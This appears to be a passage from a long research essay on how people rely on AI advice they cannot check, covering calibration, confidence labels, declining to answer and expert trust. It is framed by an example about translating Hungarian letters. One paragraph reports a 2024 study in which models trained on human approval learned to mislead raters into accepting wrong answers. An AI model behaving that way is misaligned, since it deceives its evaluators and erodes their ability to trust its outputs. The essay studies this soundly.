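The second study, which involved no AI, tested three ways to reduce the error. Some participants had to say why their prediction might be wrong before they rated their confidence. Others could bet on their predictions. A third group first practised on 20 cases, saw the correct answers, and got a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. Giving reasons and practising with feedback both made self-confidence more accurate than in an untreated group, while betting did not. People in the untreated group had the least accurate self-confidence but were more satisfied that it was appropriate than those in the two groups that had improved, so if this is typical, people who need the correction most will not ask for it.

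In the third study, 57 participants had the practice session and 60 did not. All of them then made predictions with advice from a simple statistical model that was right 75 per cent of the time and displayed its confidence. Those who had practised got more answers right. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. Ma and colleagues report less disuse but no significant change in misuse.

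The fall in disuse may have little to do with self-confidence. The study measured disuse as the share of cases with correct advice in which the participant's final answer was wrong. Suppose a participant never looks at the advice, and it is correct on 15 cases. If practice raises the number of those cases she gets right from 10 to 12, her measured disuse falls from 33 per cent to 20. Participants who practised made better predictions before seeing the advice, averaging 78 per cent correct, and the advice did not significantly improve on that. The groups also did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, how often people were right in the end when they had first disagreed with the AI. The practice session clearly taught people the task, and it may also have improved how they relied on the AI.

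Following the more confident source also had a drawback. When the AI was confident and wrong, or hesitant and right, participants who had practised made more errors than those who had not. Such cases are common even when an AI's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, as it did in Ma and colleagues' 20 test cases. The AI was right on nine of the ten cases where it was confident and six of the ten where it was hesitant, so its confidence was misleading in seven.

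The practice session needs an answer key, which the brother doesn't have for his grandmother's letters. He could practise on other Hungarian letters that someone has already translated, and what he learned about himself would carry over if those letters were about as hard as his grandmother's. Naming reasons why one might be wrong needs no answer key and also made people's self-confidence more accurate, although they found it more demanding. Ma and colleagues did not test whether it improves reliance on an AI.

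### Saying "I don't know"

Participants in both studies had to answer every question before they saw any advice. Someone using an assistant can read its advice without answering first, and can also decide that they do not know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on whether having an AI at hand changes that decision.

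The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that are rarely described online so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any of the six questions. In the first four experiments, those with AI access could choose whether to ask the model about each question. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically.

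In Study 1a, participants declined 36 per cent of questions without AI and 6 per cent with it. The tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used answers the model had given earlier. In that study, participants declined 44 per cent of questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

The later studies also recorded how often people were right. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Studies 3 and 4 showed a reminder of this rule with every question.

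| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answers shown automatically) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (AI answers shown automatically) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

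People in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average confidence closely matched their accuracy: they rated it 29.6 and were right 28 per cent of the time. With AI, their average confidence rose to 75.9 while their accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

Wrong advice from the AI must have led some participants to give up correct answers or never work them out. Participants with the AI got far fewer questions right than the group without it. If they had asked the AI only when they had no idea, they would have got as many right as that group.

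Paying people for correct answers made them consult the AI on fewer of the six questions, an average of 4.93 instead of 5.44 in Study 2 and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. In all three studies, people with AI access also got more answers right when they were paid for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to do so. They did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from a search engine.

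But payment did little to make people say "I don't know" more often. In Study 2, it had no significant effect on how often people declined to answer. In Studies 3 and 4, it made people with AI access decline about 6 percentage points more often, which was still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

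The payment rule explains part of this result. Giving an answer that has a chance p of being right earns 10p − 10(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive when p is above one half. Participants with AI access who were paid for accuracy had an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate answering was usually worthwhile. But they overestimated their chances. Based on the shares in the table, they would have lost about 38 cents on average over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI. Payment gives people a reason to decline when they think they are probably wrong, but it does not help them recognize when the AI's answer is wrong.

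Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice could not have been sensible delegation because the advice was almost always wrong. That would be true if participants had known how bad it was, but they never learned the correct answers and could not have known that the questions had been picked to make the AI fail. Like Jones and colleagues' students, they may have had good reason, from their experience with other assistants, to expect correct answers. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but often answered the others correctly.

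The design also determines how overconfident people look. If the AI had been right three times in four, people who copied its answers with a confidence of 75.9 would have been well calibrated, and declining less often would have helped them. Nobody has shown whether people would decline just as rarely if the AI were usually right. The experiments do show that people adopt an AI's answers on a kind of question where they would otherwise have judged their own ignorance well, and that they do so even when they did not ask for its help.

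### Whose performance are people judging?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this sort of behaviour "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people. The AI was GPT-4o, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The questions came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

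Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether the AI was right. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. This result is more worrying in one respect than the one about films, because participants could check these puzzles with a little arithmetic and many still missed the AI's mistakes.

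People also overrate themselves when AI helps them do better. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use an AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* identifies the AI as ChatGPT. The participants scored about 3 points above a reference norm but overestimated their scores by about 4. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

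Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. Low scorers still overrated themselves, but they no longer stood out because people at all levels did the same.

Koch (2026) draws on this work in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* to argue more generally that AI improves what people produce faster than it improves what they understand. In his account, people then judge their ability by what they produce, so their self-assessments become less accurate even as their results improve. He calls this "metacognitive decoupling" and thinks it explains the evidence better than the popular idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect.

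The figures from Fernandes and colleagues do not establish that AI causes people to overrate themselves. Kruger and Dunning found that people overrate themselves on reasoning tests even without AI. Showing that AI makes this worse would require knowing how much similar people overrate themselves on the same problems without it. Koch draws the gap as growing with AI use, but describes his diagram as illustrative.

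Koch's account of the vanished Dunning-Kruger effect is also ambiguous. Suppose two people score 10 and 16 out of 20. If both overrate themselves by 4 points, they guess 14 and 20. The Dunning-Kruger effect is gone, and their guesses still rank them correctly. If both guess 17 because the AI makes everyone's work look equally good, the weaker one is 7 points too high and the stronger one only 1, so the effect remains. Koch describes the effect as flattened or eliminated, which fits the first case, but his diagram shows nearly the same self-ratings at every skill level, which is closer to the second.

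Most of these experiments also didn't ask people how well they think they would do alone, which is the relevant question for testing Koch's claim that AI damages self-knowledge. A participant who copies an answer from an AI and says she is 76 per cent sure of it may be expressing her trust in the AI, while still knowing that she would have had no idea without it. Similarly, people who overrate a score they achieved with ChatGPT may be overrating ChatGPT.

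The evidence here is thinner and mixed. Koch cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. He also cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, in which those who practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 assistant did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse than other students in a later exam without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), the students who had used the assistant did not recognise this decline.

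However, according to Koch, von Zahn and colleagues found that an AI's explanations can improve people's ability to monitor their own thinking if the explanations show how the AI's reasoning differs from a person's. Overall, there is good evidence that people are too sure of answers they produce with an AI that is often wrong, but it is much less certain that using AI makes them misjudge what they can do by themselves. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) goes beyond this evidence in saying that research indicates heavy or unreflective AI use erodes people's ability to monitor themselves.

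Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer may explain why some studies find disuse and others misuse. The participants who rejected good advice in He and colleagues' experiment had already committed themselves to an answer. Those who accepted bad advice from Marcoccia and colleagues' AI could see its answer before they gave their own. This is only a hypothesis, since the tasks and the AIs also differed, but it matters for anyone without an answer key. If the brother reads the assistant's translation first, he may never form his own reading of the verb. He would then learn nothing from counting how often he and the assistant agree, because he would have taken his answers from it.

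## Can the AI tell people when it knows and when it does not?

If the assistant marked the lines it was unsure of, the brother could look up only those and accept the rest. Whether the marks would help him depends on how often the assistant is right, how much confidence it computes internally, and how confident its text makes him.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. When a question has options A to D, researchers can read the probability the model gives each letter and treat it as the model's confidence in that option. Users don't normally see these probabilities. The model may write "The answer is C, because ..." in the same assured prose whether it gave C a probability of 46 per cent or 96 per cent.

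Suppose the assistant translates ten verbs, with an internal confidence of 80 per cent in five of them and 60 per cent in the other five. It is calibrated if it gets four of the first five right and three of the second five. If it got only two of the first five right and still got three of the second five, its confidence would be off by 40 points in the first group and zero in the second, for an average error of 20 points. Ma and colleagues used the same measure for people's confidence in themselves.

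Calibration alone would not help the brother decide which lines to look up. An assistant that was 70 per cent confident in each of ten verbs and got seven right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which three were wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The assistant with 70 per cent confidence throughout scores 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. The calibrated assistant with two levels of confidence scores 62 per cent, and a perfect score is 100 per cent.

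### What users take from the text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. The study tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. All three models are now old. Because the trivia questions had no lettered options, the researchers had the model judge whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as the measure of its confidence.

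In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations.

| Model | Whose confidence | Average calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 10.4 points | 75% |
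| GPT-3.5 | Users', with usual explanations | 26.4 points | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | Users', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 points | 69% |
| PaLM2 | The model's | 15.4 points | 75% |
| PaLM2 | Users', with usual explanations | 29.1 points | 60% |
| PaLM2 | Users', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 22.5 points | 65% |
| GPT-4o | The model's | 14.1 points | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Users', with usual explanations | 16.5 points | 59% |
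| GPT-4o | Users', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 11.1 points | 69% |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between users' calibration error and the model's the "calibration gap". With the models' usual explanations, it was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM2, but only 2 for GPT-4o. The "discrimination gap", the difference in how well users' confidence and the model's separated right answers from wrong ones, was between 14 and 19 points for all three. The models' internal confidence therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the people reading the text.

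Part of the calibration error may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To get a spread of internal confidence, they included more hard questions than a random sample would have. GPT-4o got 63 per cent of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85 per cent of a larger sample, so a user who expected ordinary trivia would have overrated it for that reason alone. But this cannot explain the result for PaLM2, whose users had the largest error, because PaLM2 got 50 per cent of the chosen questions right and 51 per cent of the full set.

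Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Averaged over all three models, people's discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent when the model wrote only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". That difference could be due to chance. Length may also account for some of GPT-5's advantage over the human advisors in Jones and colleagues' last experiment.

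People were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for instance, they kept "not sure" answers only if the model had given them a probability of 65 per cent or less. These selected ratings, in the table's rows for matched wording, show better calibration and discrimination for all three models. With GPT-4o, users' calibration error was even lower than the model's own, perhaps because the model tended to be underconfident about its trivia answers.

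Nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout. The researchers also chose cut-offs, such as 65 per cent, to get good results from these data. But the improvement did not depend much on that choice. For GPT-3.5, the average result over all the cut-offs they tried was better than that with the usual explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants picked an option after seeing the model's, and they picked the same one 82 per cent of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

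One would expect this of people who know little about the subject. If a model is 40 per cent confident in C and the other three options are equally likely, each of those has a 20 per cent chance of being right, so someone with no other information should still pick C. A warning is more useful to people who can do something other than guess. The brother can look up the verb, and his sister can put off writing to the cousin's family until she finds someone who reads Hungarian.

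### Why models sound surer than they are

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gap but tested neither. One is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so training may favour text that is too convincing. The other is that once a model has written "The answer is C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C, even if C had a low probability beforehand.

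Some older evidence supports the first explanation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval on reading comprehension and programming tasks, then had people judge the results under a time limit. After the training, people approved more of the answers and were more likely to accept wrong ones, but the answers were not correct more often. The models were small and are now outdated, but any developer who relies on raters without the time or knowledge to check answers creates the same incentive.

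Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame for hallucination on how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it does not know.

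They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. Like Marcoccia and colleagues' payment rule, though, the penalty would do little to help a model whose internal confidence was far too high.

Developers ask their models to be open about uncertainty. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge when they are unsure or do not know, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its guidelines for model behavior, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

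Unlike the usual benchmarks, this ranking places declining to answer above giving a wrong answer. How often a model should hedge depends on how much each outcome is worth. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 2, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. The model should then decline to answer when its confidence is below 50 per cent, hedge between 50 and 75, and answer plainly above 75. If a confident wrong answer were worth −10 instead, the model should hedge between 50 and 90 per cent.

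### Showing people a label

An interface can also display the model's confidence separately from its text. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles.

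A label counted as calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. The share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated ones. The paper's summary gives these gains as "+20%" and "+2%", but they are percentage-point differences, so a rise from 30 to 50 per cent correct would count as 20.

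Misleading confidence labels led to both disuse and misuse. When correct advice was labelled low-confidence, people who had started out wrong usually kept their wrong answer. When wrong advice was labelled high-confidence, only a minority gave up correct answers. So in this experiment, underconfident labels led people to reject good advice more often than overconfident labels led them to accept bad advice.

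However, the experiment did not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. An AI that is right on 80 per cent of the answers it is 80 per cent confident in will still be wrong on one in five of them, and its high confidence will mislead people each time. The roughly calibrated AI in Ma and colleagues' experiment was misleading as often as the simulated one here. The 20-point gain shows how much people benefit when the labels show high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, which even a perfectly calibrated system would not do for every answer. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may be due to the puzzles.

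Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when its confidence label was calibrated (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the label was miscalibrated, without being told. But ratings differed much more between high-confidence and low-confidence labels (2.48 against 1.87), so people seem to have responded more to how certain the AI appeared than to whether its certainty was justified.

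### Learning what a score means

If an AI is consistently overconfident, people could in principle learn to discount its confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 trials each. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its supposed accuracy.

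The AI was "right" half the time in every group. The researchers gave one group confidence scores that roughly matched how often the AI was right. They made the scores too high for a second group and too low for a third. For the last group, they reversed the scores, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| AI's scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
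|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials, but they had more trouble with reversed scores. In the group given reversed scores, 44 per cent of people still got no more than 60 per cent of their judgements right over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups.

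Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people interpret a score:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the score on the screen and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, both between 0 and 1. The person's baseline trust is b, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone with b at 0 and w at 1 takes every score as the chance that the AI is right.

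When the score is 50 per cent, the last term is zero and only b matters. At the start, people's average b was 0.60, so they took a score of 50 per cent to mean that the AI had about a 65 per cent chance of being right. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident one, so the first group took the same score to mean about a 13 per cent chance and the second about 92 per cent.

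In the model, people change b after each trial according to how surprised they are:

new b = old b + α × (g − v)

The number g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the speed of learning. A similar rule changes w. Both rules depend on g, which participants had on every trial but users lack when they cannot check an answer. Li and Steyvers say that learning would probably be harder without feedback. In their model it would be impossible, because neither b nor w could change. With the average starting values, people would keep reading a score of 90 per cent as about 89 per cent, whatever the AI's real accuracy.

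The scores in this experiment were also unusually informative. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time. On the first table's measure of discrimination, the scores would reach over 99 per cent, compared with 75 to 78 per cent for the internal confidence of the three language models. People would therefore take longer to learn from real scores, even with feedback.

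### Scores for parts of an answer

A single score for the translated letter would not show the brother which lines to look up. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show uncertainty for smaller parts of a response. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and showed them responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a score for the whole response, and one saw a score for each step of the reasoning. The last group saw each word shaded according to the probability the model had assigned it. Participants in every group could follow links and search the web before answering.

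None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The four groups got between 62 and 66 per cent of the questions right. The group with shaded words agreed with the AI more often than the group without uncertainty information (73 per cent against 67), and the increase was about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong. People who saw scores for each reasoning step followed fewer links and made fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have let people assess the response without outside sources. If so, the scores, which were meant to encourage caution, partly replaced outside checking.

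One problem with the shading is that a word can be unlikely for reasons unrelated to the facts. A model that could equally well write "sold" or "transferred" will give each word a lower probability, even if the meaning is right. It may also give a very high probability to a wrong word.

On average, participants rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.21 out of 5 and their confidence in the AI's answers at 3.41. The gap was widest when they saw no uncertainty information (1.04 points) and narrowest when they saw scores for each reasoning step (0.57). Other averages in the same paper give gaps of 0.68 and 0.52 for these two conditions, so the step scores may have narrowed the gap only a little.

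The gap could arise even if people did not think they knew more than the AI, because they gave their final answers after seeing its response and often adopted it. Suppose a participant rates her confidence in every final answer at 4.25 and agrees with the AI on 67 per cent of the questions. When they agree, she should also rate the AI's answer at 4.25, since it is the same as hers. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, only one of them can be right, so she should rate the AI's answer about as far below the middle of the scale as hers is above it, at 1.75. Her average rating for the AI is then about 3.4, which leaves a gap of 0.8 even if she took every answer they agreed on from the AI.

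### When calibrated confidence is not enough

Even if the assistant could show a perfectly calibrated score for every line, the brother would still have to combine each score with his own reading. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a sensible person can be unable to do this well.

Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which a person has some confidence that the answer is yes and then sees the AI's confidence. A correct decision is better for the person than an incorrect one, except in one comparison where they allow a tie. They assume that a rational person follows a monotone rule, meaning that if she would decide "yes" at some pair of confidence levels, she would also decide "yes" if either level were higher and nothing else had changed.

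According to the theorem, there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone rule has a lower average payoff than the best possible rule, even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and "yes" is never less likely when the person is more confident. One such situation is the following invented example, with 200 lines in which a verb means either "sold" or "rented out".

| The brother leans towards | Assistant's confidence in "sold" | Lines where "sold" is right | Best choice |
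|---|---|---|---|
| "rented out" | 40% | 5 of 50 | "rented out" |
| "rented out" | 60% | 40 of 50 | "sold" |
| "sold" | 40% | 35 of 50 | "sold" |
| "sold" | 60% | 20 of 50 | "rented out" |

The assistant is calibrated, because "sold" is right on 40 of the 100 lines where it gives "sold" a 40 per cent chance and on 60 of the 100 where it gives 60 per cent. The brother's leaning is also informative, since "sold" is right 55 per cent of the time when he leans towards it and 45 per cent when he does not. The best choices would get 150 lines right, but they require him to choose "rented out" when he and the assistant both favour "sold". The best monotone rule chooses "sold" in the last three rows and gets 140 right.

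This could happen if the two of them usually favour "sold" together because of a shared mistake. Without an answer key, the brother would have no reason to suspect it.

A second theorem offers a remedy. An AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if "yes" never becomes less likely when one or both confidence levels rise and neither falls. In that case, some monotone rule is as good as any rule can be. If the probability of "yes" falls by at most α in such comparisons, leaving out up to a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence, then some monotone rule comes within

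α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 3/2 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

of the best average payoff. Here u(1,0) is the payoff for deciding "yes" when the truth is "no", and the other terms follow the same pattern. If right decisions pay 1 and wrong ones 0, the bracket equals 2.5, so an α of 0.02 costs at most 5 correct decisions in 100.

A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the assistant would give 10, 80, 70 and 40 per cent in the four rows. The brother could choose "sold" whenever the score was above 50 and get 150 lines right. But the assistant would need information about which way he leaned before it gave its score, and the developer would need lines with known meanings, along with similar people's own readings of them.

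Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this effect in existing data from 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising cities and detecting sarcasm. People did better with the AI's advice than without it on every task. With that advice, they did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, where the AI's confidence was also best aligned with their own. This is weak evidence because the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution because they could not vary the alignment within a single task.

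### Combining two calibrated judges

The brother could follow a fixed rule, such as going with whoever is more confident, but almost no such rule is safe. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for rules that combine the judgments of two or more judges, who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". A rule is safe, or "reliable" in the paper's terms, if its decisions are right at least as often as the least accurate judge in every possible situation.

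According to the theorem, every reliable rule must always follow the same judge when all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If that judge gives exactly 50 per cent, the rule must choose the same fixed answer every time. Any other rule will, in some situation, do worse than every one of the judges. In this example with 100 lines, going with the more confident judge does worse than both:

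| Brother's probability of "sold" | Assistant's probability of "sold" | Lines | Lines where "sold" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 25 | 10 |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. The brother gives "sold" a probability of 80 per cent on 75 lines, of which 60 are "sold", and 40 per cent on 25 lines, of which 10 are. The assistant's figures are the same. Each alone gets 75 lines right. When they disagree, the one who favours "sold" is 80 per cent confident, while the other is only 60 per cent confident in "rented out". Following the more confident judge therefore means choosing "sold" every time, which gets only 70 lines right. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

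This is consistent with the earlier rule that a person should follow whoever is more likely to be right, because that rule applies when both chances of being right are measured on the same lines. The two confidence levels here refer to different sets of lines. On the 75 lines where the brother is 80 per cent confident, the assistant is right 65 times (87 per cent), so he should follow the assistant. On the other 25, he is right 60 per cent of the time and the assistant 40, so he should follow himself. He would then get 80 of the 100 lines right. To choose this way, he would need to know how accurate the assistant is on the lines where he is fairly sure, and he cannot learn that from its scores.

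The theorem is about guarantees and does not show that combining judgements usually fails. It applies only to yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. Peng and colleagues point out that majority votes work well when the judges' errors are independent, and that a program can learn from records of predictions and outcomes when to rely on each judge. The brother cannot assume independence, because people and models may often share mistakes, and he has no record of outcomes for his grandmother's letters.

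Peng and colleagues find one safe way for the brother to contribute. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent is never wrong, so anyone can follow that judge without risk. A probability of 95 per cent is not enough, because it may be far too high on the lines where the other judge disagrees. The brother could therefore let the assistant decide and overrule it only when he is certain. For instance, he can reject a sale to a cousin who had not yet been born, however confident the assistant is.

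## What grounds for trust remain when an answer cannot be checked?

People relied on answers they could not check long before AI systems existed. The woman with the Hungarian letter could not have checked a human translator's work either. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to believe an expert whose answers one cannot check. Some of the reasons they give still hold when the expert is a machine, but others become much weaker.

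### Believing what an expert says

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something without having any evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. For example, a patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis may know nothing about hearts but know where the cardiologist trained and what other doctors think of her.

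Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and no one could have done all the work alone. Anyone who refused to believe what they had not checked themselves would have to reject much of modern science.

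Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts instead of making up their own mind. Laypeople can raise objections, but only experts can judge whether an objection is any good. He allows an exception when there is reason to think an expert is biased or lying. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the argument itself.

Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. With an AI's answer, it is often unclear where the chain ends. He counts people as experts because they have carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and outsiders can find out about that inquiry without knowing the answers. A translator has studied Hungarian and can point to the verb in a dictionary. An assistant computes its translation from patterns it learned in training, and usually nobody can trace the word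 "sold" back to particular texts. If it cites a dictionary entry, the woman can follow the citation to someone who had evidence. Otherwise, her reasons for trusting the translation have to come from what she can learn about the assistant.

### Choosing between rivals

Hardwig later called this kind of trust blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this went too far, because laypeople can often find evidence about who knows more. He considered someone who hears two experts contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. But *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople's judgements reliably become better justified when they try to settle such conflicts.

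If the woman asked a second assistant and it translated the verb as "rented out", she would face Goldman's problem. She could ask each assistant to defend its reading. Most of what they wrote about Hungarian grammar would be beyond her, but they might also mention things she knows about. If one argued that her grandmother must have moved out in 1951, and the woman had a 1958 photograph of her grandmother in the house, she could reject that argument without knowing any Hungarian.

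Goldman thinks she could also learn from how the debate goes. An expert who answers every point probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered, because people find it hard to keep producing plausible rebuttals on a subject they do not understand. A language model can produce such rebuttals for either side, as GPT-5 did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge even in people, since lawyers can coach witnesses. Both assistants reply quickly and smoothly whatever they know, so she could not use speed or smoothness to choose between them.

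The woman might ask several more assistants and go with the majority. Another opinion counts as extra evidence only if its source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many followers he has.

Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, so the odds that its reading is right are 9 to 1, and a second assistant agrees with it. If the second would agree 80 per cent of the time whether the first was right or wrong, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If it would agree 80 per cent of the time when the first was right but only 20 per cent when it was wrong, the odds rise to 36 to 1. For the two AIs with shared errors in the earlier example, agreement raises the odds only to about 10 to 1. Goldman thought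 that laypeople could often expect scientists to be partly independent, because scientists criticise each other's work. The measured correlations between models' errors make this assumption less safe for AI.

Laypeople can often find evidence of interests and biases more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI developer has a similar interest in good results when it reports its own model's accuracy. But it gains nothing from translating a Hungarian verb as "sold" rather than "rented out", so knowing its interests would not help the woman choose a reading. Developers also share an incentive to build assistants that people find convincing. Goldman notes that outsiders find it especially hard to detect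 a bias throughout a field, because they have no unbiased expert for comparison.

### Auditing a sample

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Laypeople can often use it because many claims that only an expert can judge today become easy to judge later. Only an astronomer can predict a solar eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right town on the day can see whether it happens. A car owner who can't diagnose an engine problem can still tell whether the engine runs after the mechanic's repair. Lucky guesses are unlikely in such cases because there are so many possible wrong answers.

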